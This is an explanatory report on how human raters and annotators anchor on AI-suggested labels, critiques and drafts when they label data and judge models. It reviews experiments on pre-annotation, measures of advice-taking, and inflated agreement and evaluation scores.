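# How human raters anchor on AI outputs when they label data and judge models

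## Human feedback in AI training and what anchoring means

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters or annotators, to label data, compare model answers and correct model text. They use the results to train and test their models. Many raters now make their decisions after seeing a model's suggested label, its criticism of the answer under review, or its draft. Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a value they have already seen. Experiments have found that suggested labels shift the labels people give. This is a problem because developers collect human judgments to get information that did not come from the model.

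Developers show raters AI suggestions partly to save money. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes labelling jobs that take days instead of weeks with pre-annotation, where a machine fills in the labels first and people approve or correct them. The other reason is that some AI work is hard for people to judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, starts from the premise that supervision gets harder as a system's abilities exceed the supervisor's. For very capable systems, the plan therefore uses AI in the oversight rather than relying purely on people. Methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided are called scalable oversight, or "amplified oversight" at Google DeepMind.

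### Where human judgments enter

In the simplest use of human feedback, people label a dataset of examples and a model learns to reproduce the labels. Another set of labels, kept out of training, serves as the gold standard, which is the set of answers that count as correct when someone scores the model. With chatbots, raters now also write example answers or edit a model's, record which of two answers is better (a preference label), and grade finished models.

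Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, combines most of these tasks. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Both models are now obsolete, but the paper's outline of the process is still the easiest introduction to the subject.

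1. Raters write example answers. The InstructGPT set covered about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model), and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers.
2. Raters rank several model answers to the same prompt. They saw between four and nine at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six preference labels, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
3. Developers train a reward model on those preference labels. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B: 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). Equal scores mean 50 percent; a lead of one point means about 73 percent.
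4. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its scores rise. A penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1 limits how hard it can exploit flaws in the reward model. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all.

People then also evaluated the result. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. They also marked individual faults, such as whether an answer contained made-up information.

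The raters who produced the training data had been screened and trained, yet they agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons. A suggestion can probably change the outcome most easily in the close calls where they disagree.

AI raters can now supply some of the feedback that contractors used to give. As Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity*, developers still use human input to train these raters and human judgments to evaluate them.

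### What the rater sees before deciding

Suppose a rater has to check the sentence "The Danube flows through nine countries" from a chatbot's answer. The right number is ten, so the correct label is "inaccurate". Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave raters this kind of task, with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models.

Retrieved evidence is the weakest form of help. The rater sees search results and quoted passages about the river but still has to count the countries and decide. A critique goes further because it directs the rater's attention to one point, for instance that a count of nine seems to leave out Moldova. A verdict with reasons gives the rater a conclusion and the argument for it, sometimes with a confidence figure.

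A pre-filled answer puts the AI's choice where the rater's own answer should go. In Beck and colleagues' version, raters saw an emissions figure from a company report, were told it came from an AI, and marked it correct or incorrect. Some raters also had to type in the right figure when they marked one incorrect, so disagreeing took them more work than agreeing. The most extreme case is a full draft, such as a rewritten paragraph about the Danube for the rater to polish. A draft makes dozens of small choices, such as which facts to include, in what order, and in what tone, and the rater may never notice that most of them are choices.

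This order reflects how much of the decision the machine has already made. Anchoring could plausibly increase in the same order, but that needs checking for each form. To do this, Jain and colleagues compared nine assisted versions of their checking screen with an unassisted one.

### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in groups that got a 10 and 45 percent in groups that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

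An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median guess was 2,250. Among students who saw the same numbers in ascending order, the median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from that partial result.

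Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Confirmation bias, as Beck and colleagues describe it, leads people to favour information that fits what they already believe and disregard what contradicts it. Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias can all lead to the same wrong label, but they have different causes. Anchoring requires only a value, which is why a number from a wheel of fortune can influence estimates about the United Nations even though nobody thinks the wheel is informative. Automation bias depends on the source being a machine. A rater who would have double-checked a stranger's claim about the Danube accepts the same claim because the system produced it. Confirmation bias requires an existing belief and affects how people treat later evidence, as when a rater who thinks the answer is nine skims past the page that lists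 ten.

A single pre-filled label can trigger all of these causes at once. For example, a rater who sees the label "accurate" may take it as a starting point, assume the machine has checked, and then look for passages that support it. An experimenter can separate the causes, for example by telling one group that a suggestion came from a person and another group that the same suggestion came from an AI. The finished dataset does not show which causes influenced the rater, so the usual measures count outcomes without identifying their cause.

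Some people instead distrust algorithmic advice, more so after they have seen it err, and reject correct suggestions. Researchers call this under-reliance, and they call following a wrong suggestion over-reliance. Appropriate reliance, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines it, requires avoiding both.

### Measuring the pull

For numerical judgments the usual measure is the weight of advice:

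weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the rater first estimates a 40 percent chance that the Danube sentence is accurate, then sees the AI's estimate of 80 percent and settles on 70. The weight is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75. It would be 0 if the rater ignored the advice and 1 if the rater adopted it outright.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested the advice would be poor, 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested expertise. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports averages in the same range, with 38 and 41 percent for two recent AI advisers and 44 percent for a human expert.

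The measure has three weaknesses. When the advice is close to the first estimate, the denominator approaches zero and the ratio means little, which is why the 2026 study dropped rounds with a gap below five units. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that an average can also mislead. A mean of 0.3 could come from ten raters who all shift a little, or from seven who ignore the advice and three who copy it. The formula also needs an initial estimate, which raters who are shown a pre-filled label usually haven't made. Making one may change the result, because people also anchor on their own first answer. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives this as an explanation for why people discount advice. The modest weights in these studies may therefore understate how much a suggestion influences raters who see it before making their own estimate.

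Anchoring on drafts needs a different measure. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) had participants write plans and computed how similar each submitted plan was to the AI's text. When participants had asked for the AI's advice, 53 percent of their plans were more than 80 percent similar to its text, compared with 5 percent when they had declined the advice.

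For labels, the crudest measure of anchoring is the share of final answers that match the AI's, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the agreement fraction. It includes cases in which the rater would have agreed anyway. The adoption rate excludes those cases. It is the share of suggestions the rater adopts when their blind label (given without seeing any suggestion) would have been different.

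An invented example shows how the measures are related. An AI labels 100 sentences as accurate or inaccurate and gets 80 right. One group of raters sees the AI's labels, and a comparable group labels the same sentences without seeing them.

| | AI label right (80 sentences) | AI label wrong (20 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters shown the AI label: same label | 76 | 8 |
| Raters shown the AI label: other label | 4 | 12 |
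| Blind raters: same label as the AI | 64 | 5 |
| Blind raters: other label | 16 | 15 |

Beck and colleagues define undercorrection as the share of wrong suggestions that raters accept, which here is 8 of 20, or 40 percent. Overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that raters reject, which here is 4 of 80, or 5 percent. Neither formula uses data from the blind group.

The adoption rate is the share of blind raters' disagreements with the AI that disappear when raters see its labels. Blind raters disagreed with the AI's wrong labels 15 times, and raters who saw those labels disagreed 12 times, so the adoption rate was 3 of 15, or 20 percent. For right labels it was 12 of 16, or 75 percent. The calculation assumes that nobody who would have agreed with a label blind rejects it on seeing it. Raters who saw the AI's labels accepted eight wrong ones, an undercorrection rate of 40 percent.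 Reading that rate alone would attribute all eight errors to the suggestion, but five would have occurred without it, because people also mislabeled those sentences on their own.

### Learning from a suggestion, or anchoring on it

Raters are often right to move toward a suggestion. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is systematically high or low, the most accurate weighted average gives the advice a weight of V_own / (V_own + V_advice), where V is the variance of each source's errors. Two equally accurate sources get a weight of 0.5 each. The rater who went from 40 to 70 gave the AI's suggestion a weight of 0.75, which is optimal if the AI's error variance is a third of the rater's own.

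By this standard, people tend to move too little. Bailey and colleagues treat a 50 percent shift toward a peer's estimate as rational and put the typical shift at around 30 percent. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants missed an average of 13 percent in accuracy gains because they trusted themselves more than the facts warranted. People do respond to the quality of advice, though. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. As a sensible learner would, they gave an AI's recommendation more weight when they thought it more accurate and less when they were more confident in their own judgment.

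The size of a shift doesn't show whether someone has learned from a number or anchored on it. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, starting points 55 points apart produced estimates 20 points apart, a shift of about 36 percent toward a number that carried no information. Bailey and colleagues report a 37 percent shift toward advice from neutral advisers. The designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but the shifts are almost the same size, even though the first is pure error and the second is too cautious.

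A better test compares raters who see suggestions with blind raters on the items where the suggestion is wrong. In the invented example, suggestions raised overall accuracy from 79 to 88 percent. A developer who looked only at that total would miss that accuracy fell from 75 to 60 percent on the 20 sentences the AI got wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the adoption measure to ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When the AI disagreed with people's own answers, they adopted its answer in 34 percent of the cases where it was right. Where it was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80 percent of cases, so they adopted wrong advice about 20 percent of the time. People were somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad, but they were reluctant to take either.

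Jain and colleagues define over-reliance by the same comparison with unassisted raters. On sentences where their AI had low confidence and reached the wrong verdict, unassisted raters were right 61.5 percent of the time. Raters who saw search results and quoted evidence were right 64.0 percent of the time, which was no real change. On sentences the AI got right, the same evidence raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised it to 86 percent where the AI was right, but lowered it significantly below that of unassisted raters where the AI was wrong, so only this fuller display led to over-reliance by their definition.

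A rater can fail this test while acting reasonably. A rater who knows that the AI is right nine times in ten, but cannot tell when it is wrong, will get the most labels right by accepting all of its answers. But the developer who paid for human labels then gets back the model's own labels, including its mistakes.

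## How suggested labels change the labels people give

The classic case for pre-annotation comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English. A program gave each word a part-of-speech tag, such as "plural noun" or "past-tense verb", and people corrected the tags. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes an experiment that supported this method. Four raters with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts of 2,000 words by hand, then corrected the program's tags in four others. Correcting took 20 minutes per 1,000 words, compared with 44 for tagging by hand. Raters disagreed with one another on 4.1 percent of words when they corrected and 7.2 percent when they tagged by hand. Measured against a benchmark, their error rate was 4.0 percent when correcting and 5.4 percent when tagging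 by hand.

Correcting suggested tags was faster, more consistent and more accurate than tagging by hand. The speed gain is too large to doubt, but the study's design favoured correcting. Every rater tagged by hand first, so they had more practice by the time they corrected, and their training had included 15 hours of correcting but only six of tagging. The benchmark is a bigger worry. The researchers made it by converting and hand-correcting tags from the Brown Corpus, an older collection that the tagging program had also learned from. If the program suggested a mistake common in the Brown Corpus and a hurried rater missed it, the mistake could count as correct because the benchmark contained it too.

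Many later projects, in German, French, Arabic and other languages, also started from machine output. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) studied how this affected the errors left after correction. They trained versions of a part-of-speech tagger on between 10 and about 38,000 sentences, which gave them suggestions of known accuracy, from 66.5 to 96.4 percent. Two raters tagged 50 sentences by hand and later corrected machine tags on the same sentences, half from the best tagger and half from one that was only 81.6 percent accurate.

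| Accuracy (percent) | By hand | Correcting machine tags |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger rater, best tagger | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| Stronger rater, poor tagger | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Weaker rater, best tagger | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| Weaker rater, poor tagger | 94.6 | 95.2 |

Any suggestions helped the weaker rater, but poor ones lowered the stronger rater's score by more than two points. The stronger rater's mistakes were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. Both raters said they had concentrated harder without suggested tags.

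The kind of error changed as well. When the stronger rater worked by hand, the mistakes were scattered. With the best tagger's suggestions, the same rater repeatedly marked past participles as adjectives, a mistake the tagger regularly made. Accuracy was almost identical in the two cases, but the repeated mistake is more harmful because a model trained on it learns it as a rule, while scattered mistakes contain no pattern to learn. With only two raters and 25 sentences for each comparison, this is more of a case study than a measurement.

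### One set of sentences, three gold standards

The experiment in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) is the best point of comparison for later studies. Its parsing programs are long out of date, but its design separates effects that most newer studies leave mixed together.

The task was part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing. Dependency parsing identifies which other word each word depends on (its head) and how the two are related. In "She reads long books", "long" depends on "books" as a modifier, and "books" depends on "reads" as its object. The raters were five MIT students who had trained for two months and then worked on similar material for five months. The experiment used 360 sentences (6,979 words) from essays by learners of English.

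For each sentence, the researchers assigned the five students to their roles at random:

1. One student labelled the sentence from scratch, and a second student reviewed those labels. The result was the human gold standard.
2. A third student reviewed the output of a parser called Turbo, which produced the Turbo gold standard.
3. A fourth student reviewed the output of another parser, RBG, which produced the RBG gold standard.
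4. The fifth student served as a judge and ranked the versions wherever they differed.

Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels. They also could not approve a line by leaving it unchanged, because each line carried a mark that they had to delete or replace with a correction.

Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against all three gold standards. "Structure" here means the share of words to which a parser gave both the right head and the right relation.

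| Gold standard | Turbo: tags | Turbo: structure | RBG: tags | RBG: structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95.3 | 82.3 | 95.6 | 82.1 |
| Turbo output, reviewed | 97.6 | 89.2 | 96.6 | 84.9 |
| RBG output, reviewed | 96.4 | 84.4 | 97.8 | 87.9 |

The Turbo and RBG parsers score equally well against the human standard. Each beats the other by an average of 3.9 points on structure when the standard is made from its own output, so someone comparing them would conclude that whichever parser was used to make the standard was clearly better.

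The table also yields an adoption rate, the share of people's disagreements with a program that disappeared when they reviewed its output. Turbo's structure labels differed from the human standard on 17.7 percent of words, but they differed from the labels people gave after reviewing Turbo's output on only 10.8 percent, so the adoption rate was about 39 percent. For RBG it was 32 percent, and for part-of-speech tags it was 49 percent with either program. The rates were this high even though the people were trained and had detailed guidelines.

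Each parser also scored higher on the other parser's standard than on the human one, by 2.5 points on average for structure, even though the reviewers of one parser's output never saw the other's. This is probably because both parsers had learned from the same data and made many of the same choices. When a reviewer accepts one of these choices, every parser that shares it scores higher. Pre-annotating with one parser and testing another therefore removes only part of the bias.

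The parsers' higher scores are a problem unless the reviewers moved toward better labels. To test this, judges ranked the competing labels without knowing where each came from. They preferred the human-based label to the Turbo-based one in 64 percent of disagreements over tags, 64 percent of those over heads and 62 percent of those over relations. They preferred it to the RBG-based one in 57, 61 and 58 percent, respectively, though the result for tags could have been chance.

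Most of the damage came from mistakes that only one parser made. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed, judges preferred the human label in 74 to 85 percent of cases. When both parsers had proposed the label, that preference fell to 52 percent for both tags and relations, which is no better than chance, and to 58 percent for heads, which was still significant. Because labels that both parsers proposed were not clearly worse than human ones, Berzak and colleagues proposed that people review only those and label the rest from scratch. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a project on historical documents, also uses machine disagreement, by showing reviewers two conflicting outputs instead of one suggestion.

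Anchoring also affected the human standard. The second student saw the first one's labels and left about 95 percent of the structure labels unchanged. But those labels came from a person, so the anchoring gave neither parser an advantage. Seeing a label was enough to influence reviewers, and trust in machines can hardly explain the result because they did not know which labels came from a machine.

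### Crowdworkers and themes in conversation

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested suggested labels on a task that leaves much more room for interpretation than grammar, which has set rules. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Raters marked which of 20 themes each quote touched on, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "getting back to normal". The 410 raters, recruited online, made more than 7,000 annotations. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

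One group worked without help. A second saw a line under the quote listing themes suggested by GPT-4. A third saw the same line with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted among the answer options. The researchers also repeated parts of the experiment with the open model Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of raters chose 40 percent of its themes. When they saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on the display. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI made little difference, which fits the result with the parsers. The display mattered more for unanimity. All five raters chose GPT-4's theme 8 percent of the time without suggestions and 38 percent when the theme was already highlighted.

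A majority vote probably makes the change look larger than it was for any one person. If each of five raters independently has a 45 percent chance of choosing a theme, at least three of them will choose it about 41 percent of the time. If each rater's chance rises to 70 percent, the majority figure rises to about 84 percent. This is only an illustration, because real themes vary in how obvious they are, but it shows how a vote that normally cancels individual mistakes can magnify a shift that all the raters share.

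Schroeder and colleagues also measured how good GPT-4 would look if its labels were scored against the raters'. They used the F1 score, which combines two proportions:

- precision, the share of the model's labels that match the gold standard;
- recall, the share of the gold standard's labels that the model found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If raters assign a theme to 10 of 200 quotes and a model assigns it to 20, of which 6 match, precision is 6/20, or 0.30, and recall is 6/10, or 0.60, so F1 is 0.40. Plain accuracy would be 91 percent, because neither the raters nor the model assign the theme to most quotes. F1 ignores those easy cases, so it is more informative for rare labels.

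Against the labels of unassisted raters, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47. Against the labels of raters who had seen its suggestions, it was 0.79. The model's output was the same in both cases. Llama rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. (How such inflation carries over into training and published test results is a matter for a later section.)

Individual themes differed widely from the averages. GPT-4's score went from 0.20 to 0.76 for "health education and support" but stayed at 0.81 for "discussion of post-pandemic future". "Basing decisions on data" had been the rarest reason people gave for their vaccine decisions, with four occurrences. Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions used that label 19 times, which tied it for second most common. A health department using these labels to plan a campaign could draw a different conclusion about what mattered to people in the city.

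The extra fifteen occurrences may be real references to data that GPT-4 noticed and crowdworkers missed. Schroeder and colleagues suggest instead that the model may understand some themes differently from people, in which case assisted raters gradually adopt its definition. Their experiment cannot show which explanation is right because it had no counterpart to Berzak's blind judges. An F1 of 0.47 against an unassisted majority measures agreement with five people hired online, who often disagreed with each other.

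Assisted raters took longer, with group averages of 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds for unassisted raters. But they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for some or all of the difference. Assisted raters reported more confidence in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than unassisted raters, but the checks used quotes on which nearly everyone had agreed in a trial run, so they could detect raters who weren't reading but not those who read the quotes and deferred to the suggestions.

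### Experts with a model's list of topics

Crowdworkers on a vague task are probably the easiest to influence, and Schroeder and colleagues say that specialists might behave differently. An earlier study, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), offers some evidence on this. It had four policy experts analyse interviews about AI policy in India, with and without help from a version of GPT-4.

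The experts first drew up lists of topics. Two worked without GPT-4's list, found 14 and 21 topics, and merged these into a list of 27. The other two started from GPT-4's 22 topics, found 14 and 12, and merged these into 12. They mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics rather than adding their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five that GPT-4 had missed: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. These five took up little of the interviews, but the experts argued hard to keep policing and surveillance. If all four had started from the model's list, it seems quite likely that some of the five would never have come up.

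A missing suggestion also influences raters. They can reject a wrong label when they see it, but nothing prompts them to add a topic that is missing from the list. Fort and Sagot mention an earlier study in which raters marking names in a text tended to overlook those that the software had not already marked.

The experts next assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs of four new interviews. Each expert labeled one interview with GPT-4's assignments on the screen and another without them, so every interview was labeled once with suggestions and once without. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Agreement between the experts and GPT-4 rose from 43.9 percent without suggestions to 71.5 percent with them. The increase ranged from 9 to 48 points across the four interviews.

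The experts also worked much faster, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one who was slowed by interruptions. Schroeder's raters got no such benefit. The experts said they questioned the model's rather general labels at first but grew more comfortable with them as they went on.

Four people and four interviews are too few for a precise estimate. Each comparison is also between different experts, so some of the difference may come from the person rather than the suggestions. Still, the differences consistently go in the same direction, which is hard to explain without the suggestions and shows that expertise alone doesn't protect against anchoring.

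### Two projects in which suggestions helped

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had 21 professional translators judge German translations from a research competition. The translators highlighted the errors in each short passage, then scored it from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a tool built on GPT-4 had already highlighted suspected errors but did not suggest a score. The translators could delete, move or add highlights. The tool was meant to highlight too much, since deleting a false alarm is easier than finding a missed error.

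When a tool highlighted errors for translators in advance, the time per highlighted error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but the time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. The time per error fell more because assisted translators ended up with 1.63 highlighted errors per passage, compared with 0.45 for unassisted translators. Much of the apparent gain in speed comes from highlights that the tool had made and the translators left in place.

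Zouhar and colleagues looked for automation bias and found little. The translators made as many corrections at the end of the job as at the beginning, so they did not start approving text blindly. The researchers also planted nonsense in some passages, for instance by changing "again yesterday" to "squirrels are never", and made sure the tool did not highlight it. Assisted translators marked 71 percent of these errors, compared with 56 percent for unassisted ones. They also became warier of the tool, accepting 84 percent of its highlights just before such a passage and 73 percent just after it.

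These tests show that the translators kept looking beyond the highlights, but not how often they accepted a wrong highlight, because nobody planted false ones. The threefold rise in marked errors could mean that unassisted translators miss many errors or that assisted translators accept false highlights. The first explanation has decent support, since unassisted translators failed to mark 44 percent of some very crude errors, and the assisted scores for individual passages matched a separate set of expert annotations better than the unassisted scores did.

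Some anchoring still occurred. The translators set the scores themselves, but the average fell from 81.8 to 76.7, probably because the highlights drew their attention to faults. A translation system based on GPT-4 came first in both the tool's ranking and the assisted one, which Zouhar and colleagues take as a sign that their method favours systems built on the same model as the tool. This resembles the parser bias that Berzak found eight years earlier.

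*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied experts who work on the Global Terrorism Database. These experts read news reports about an attack and record facts such as the country, the target and the number of casualties. In the experiment, they recorded nine facts for each of 212 sets of reports. They worked 25 percent faster when they could see a language model's answers and used those answers 60 percent of the time.

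Gu and colleagues report that when the experts had not seen the model's answers, they still gave the same ones more than 55 percent of the time. This figure and the 60 percent come from different measurements, so subtracting one from the other would not reliably measure the model's influence. But they suggest that the experts mostly accepted answers they would have written anyway, in which case the suggestions could save time without changing most of those answers.

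The main danger is that models invent facts that the reports don't contain. When the correct entry was "not available", most of the models that Gu and colleagues tested recognised this only about a quarter of the time and otherwise made something up. To catch an invented number of wounded, a rater has to read all the reports and confirm that none of them gives a number, but the suggestion was supposed to save the rater that work.

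### What separates the good cases from the bad

Subjectivity seems to only partly explain why suggestions change some labels more than others. It fits the broad pattern, since the largest shifts came from Schroeder's themes and Choi's topics, and the best results came from casualty reports and translation errors. But Gu's experts took the model's answer for the country 92 percent of the time and for the location only 40 percent, although location was vaguer. They evidently took the suggestion most often where it was most often right. In Schroeder's data, seeing the suggestions closed about 70 percent of the distance to a perfect score on the contested theme "health education and support". It closed more than 80 percent on "mistrust or skepticism", where GPT-4 and the unassisted raters had agreed far better to begin with. The gap between themes and grammar also shrinks after accounting for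 the effect of majority voting.

Subjectivity clearly makes a bad shift in labels harder to detect. Berzak could ask a judge which label was better and get a consistent answer. For "basing decisions on data", there may be no agreed answer, so nobody could show that the assisted raters were wrong.

Skill seems to reduce anchoring but not eliminate it. Fort and Sagot cite a study of Hindi and Bangla in which machine tags influenced untrained raters more than trained ones. Yet Berzak's students, who had months of practice, and Choi's expert raters still shifted a long way toward the suggested labels. Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found in *Pre-annotation Matters* that people labelling an Alsatian dialect adjusted their effort on corrections according to how good the machine's labels seemed. That is sensible, but it makes raters most likely to miss a plausible mistake when the system is generally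 good. This should become the typical case, since current models are much better than the GPT-4 of these studies.

Another possible safeguard is to ask raters for a separate final decision that the machine has not filled in, such as the translators' score. Those scores agreed well with outside annotations, but they still dropped by five points. Schroeder's raters were also free to ignore the line of suggestions, but they mostly used it.

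A simpler explanation that covers more of the results is that raters move toward suggestions nearly everywhere, and that whether this helps depends on whether the suggestions are more accurate than the rater. Fort and Sagot's weaker rater improved with a good tagger because the tagger was more accurate than the rater. Their stronger rater got worse with a poor tagger. The translators were missing errors that the tool could find, while the parsers were less accurate than the students who corrected their output. This is an interpretation of studies that used different tasks, raters and measures. Confirming it would take an experiment that varied both the quality of the suggestions and the skill of the raters, with far more people than Fort and Sagot's two.

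Even good suggestions don't suit every purpose. Gu's experts want a correct database, so it hardly matters whether a person or a model first wrote "Pakistan". But if someone uses the labels to score the model that suggested them, or a similar model, every adopted answer counts in the model's favour, whether it is right or wrong. Zouhar and colleagues therefore advise against using their method to evaluate automatic quality metrics.

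Raters can get some of the benefit of suggestions even if they label the text first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, raters saw the model's output only after making their own judgments. The output still included things they had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian.

### Why agreement between raters stops measuring quality

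A developer who cannot check every label usually looks at inter-annotator agreement. Two people who work separately and reach the same answer are probably right, because independent mistakes rarely coincide. When both have seen the same suggestion, their mistakes are no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is correct.

Suppose two raters mark sentences as accurate or inaccurate, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 percent of sentences (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose both see labels from an AI that is right only 60 percent of the time, and each accepts its label without checking on a random 70 percent of sentences. Each rater's accuracy falls to 66 percent, but their agreement rises to 79 percent because both repeat the AI's label on about half the sentences. A developer who saw only the agreement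 figure would think the labels had improved.

Agreement between raters rose in nearly all of these experiments. On the Penn Treebank, disagreement fell by almost half. Agreement between Fort and Sagot's two raters rose from 0.947 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect agreement, when they corrected the best tagger's output. With the poor tagger, it barely changed, at 0.944. Gu's experts agreed more when they could see the model's answers, and the rise was largest on sets of reports that the model had put together, many of which were faulty. Gu and colleagues took this to mean that the suggestions helped. It could equally mean that experts confused by a set of reports fell back on the same suggestion.

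In Zouhar's experiment, showing translators the tool's highlights raised the correlation between different translators from 0.327 to 0.671 when the researchers calculated scores from the highlighted errors. They attribute this rise to the highlights that the translators shared. For scores that the translators chose themselves, the correlation rose from 0.376 to 0.533, which the researchers see as a sign of better quality. They may be partly right, given the match with outside annotations, but higher agreement doesn't prove it, because the same highlights also influenced those scores. Translators who redid passages two months later were also more consistent with their earlier scores in the assisted version (0.486 against 0.222), but this comparison has the same problem, because they had the tool's highlights both times.

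Shared suggestions can also create false disagreement, as Berzak and colleagues point out, when only one of two raters who would otherwise have agreed follows the machine. On balance, though, suggestions usually raise measured agreement. To find out how often people agree without them, Berzak and colleagues had pairs of students label 300 newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank with no machine output, and another student reviewed each version. The pairs agreed on 95.7 percent of part-of-speech tags. Automatic taggers had for years scored above 97 percent on the same part of the collection.

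The programs scored higher than the students. They may have been more consistent, and they had learned the Treebank's conventions from a very large number of examples. But people made the answer key by correcting a program's tags, so part of the programs' lead could also come from agreement with earlier software.

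## Why reviewers let wrong suggestions through

Raters in these experiments approved wrong suggestions even though they could reject any of them and many knew enough to do so. Laziness is part of the explanation, but so are raters' expectations of the machine, their feelings about AI, and errors that are too rare or too subtle for them to notice. The cause matters because paying people to concentrate won't help them spot a mistake they don't understand.

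Beck and colleagues tested several causes in one experiment, using the emissions task described earlier. Their 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States each checked ten tables from company reports, and every screen showed the rules for a correct figure. The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why. They modelled the errors on ones language models had made with similar reports.

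The researchers varied three features of the task at random, with two versions of each, which made eight groups:

- Half of the raters had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- Half saw three correct suggestions at the start, and half saw three wrong ones.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10 percent.

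Only the last seven tables counted toward the results. Everyone saw the same suggestions for these, and four of the seven were wrong.

### The cost of disagreeing

Raters who had to type in the right figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones. In their abstract, Beck and colleagues mention only the increase in accepted wrong suggestions and describe it as reduced engagement. Yet accuracy was no lower overall, as these raters handled 68 percent of suggestions correctly, compared with 66 percent for the others. The difference was statistically significant in the raw comparison but disappeared in a regression that controlled for the raters' background, attitudes and time on the task.

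This looks more like a change in how sure raters wanted to be before calling a suggestion wrong than a drop in attention. Because of the text box, answering "incorrect" took more work, so raters in doubt chose "correct". Only some of those doubts were justified. The box may also have helped some raters, since looking for the right figure could show them that the suggested one was right after all.

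The effect on a dataset depends on how many suggestions are wrong. Suppose a text box makes raters miss five more of every 100 wrong suggestions but stops them from rejecting five of every 100 right ones. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, as in this experiment, accuracy falls by 0.7 points. If only one in 20 is wrong, accuracy rises by 4.5 points. The additional errors that get through are the model's own, which the developer hired the raters to catch, so the developer may have reason to reject the text box even when it raises accuracy.

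### What raters expect of the machine

In a study by Beck and colleagues, raters who began with three wrong suggestions treated later suggestions much like raters who began with three right ones. The researchers had expected first impressions to matter. They suggest that raters may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table afresh. It's also possible that some raters missed the early errors and so had no reason to lose trust.

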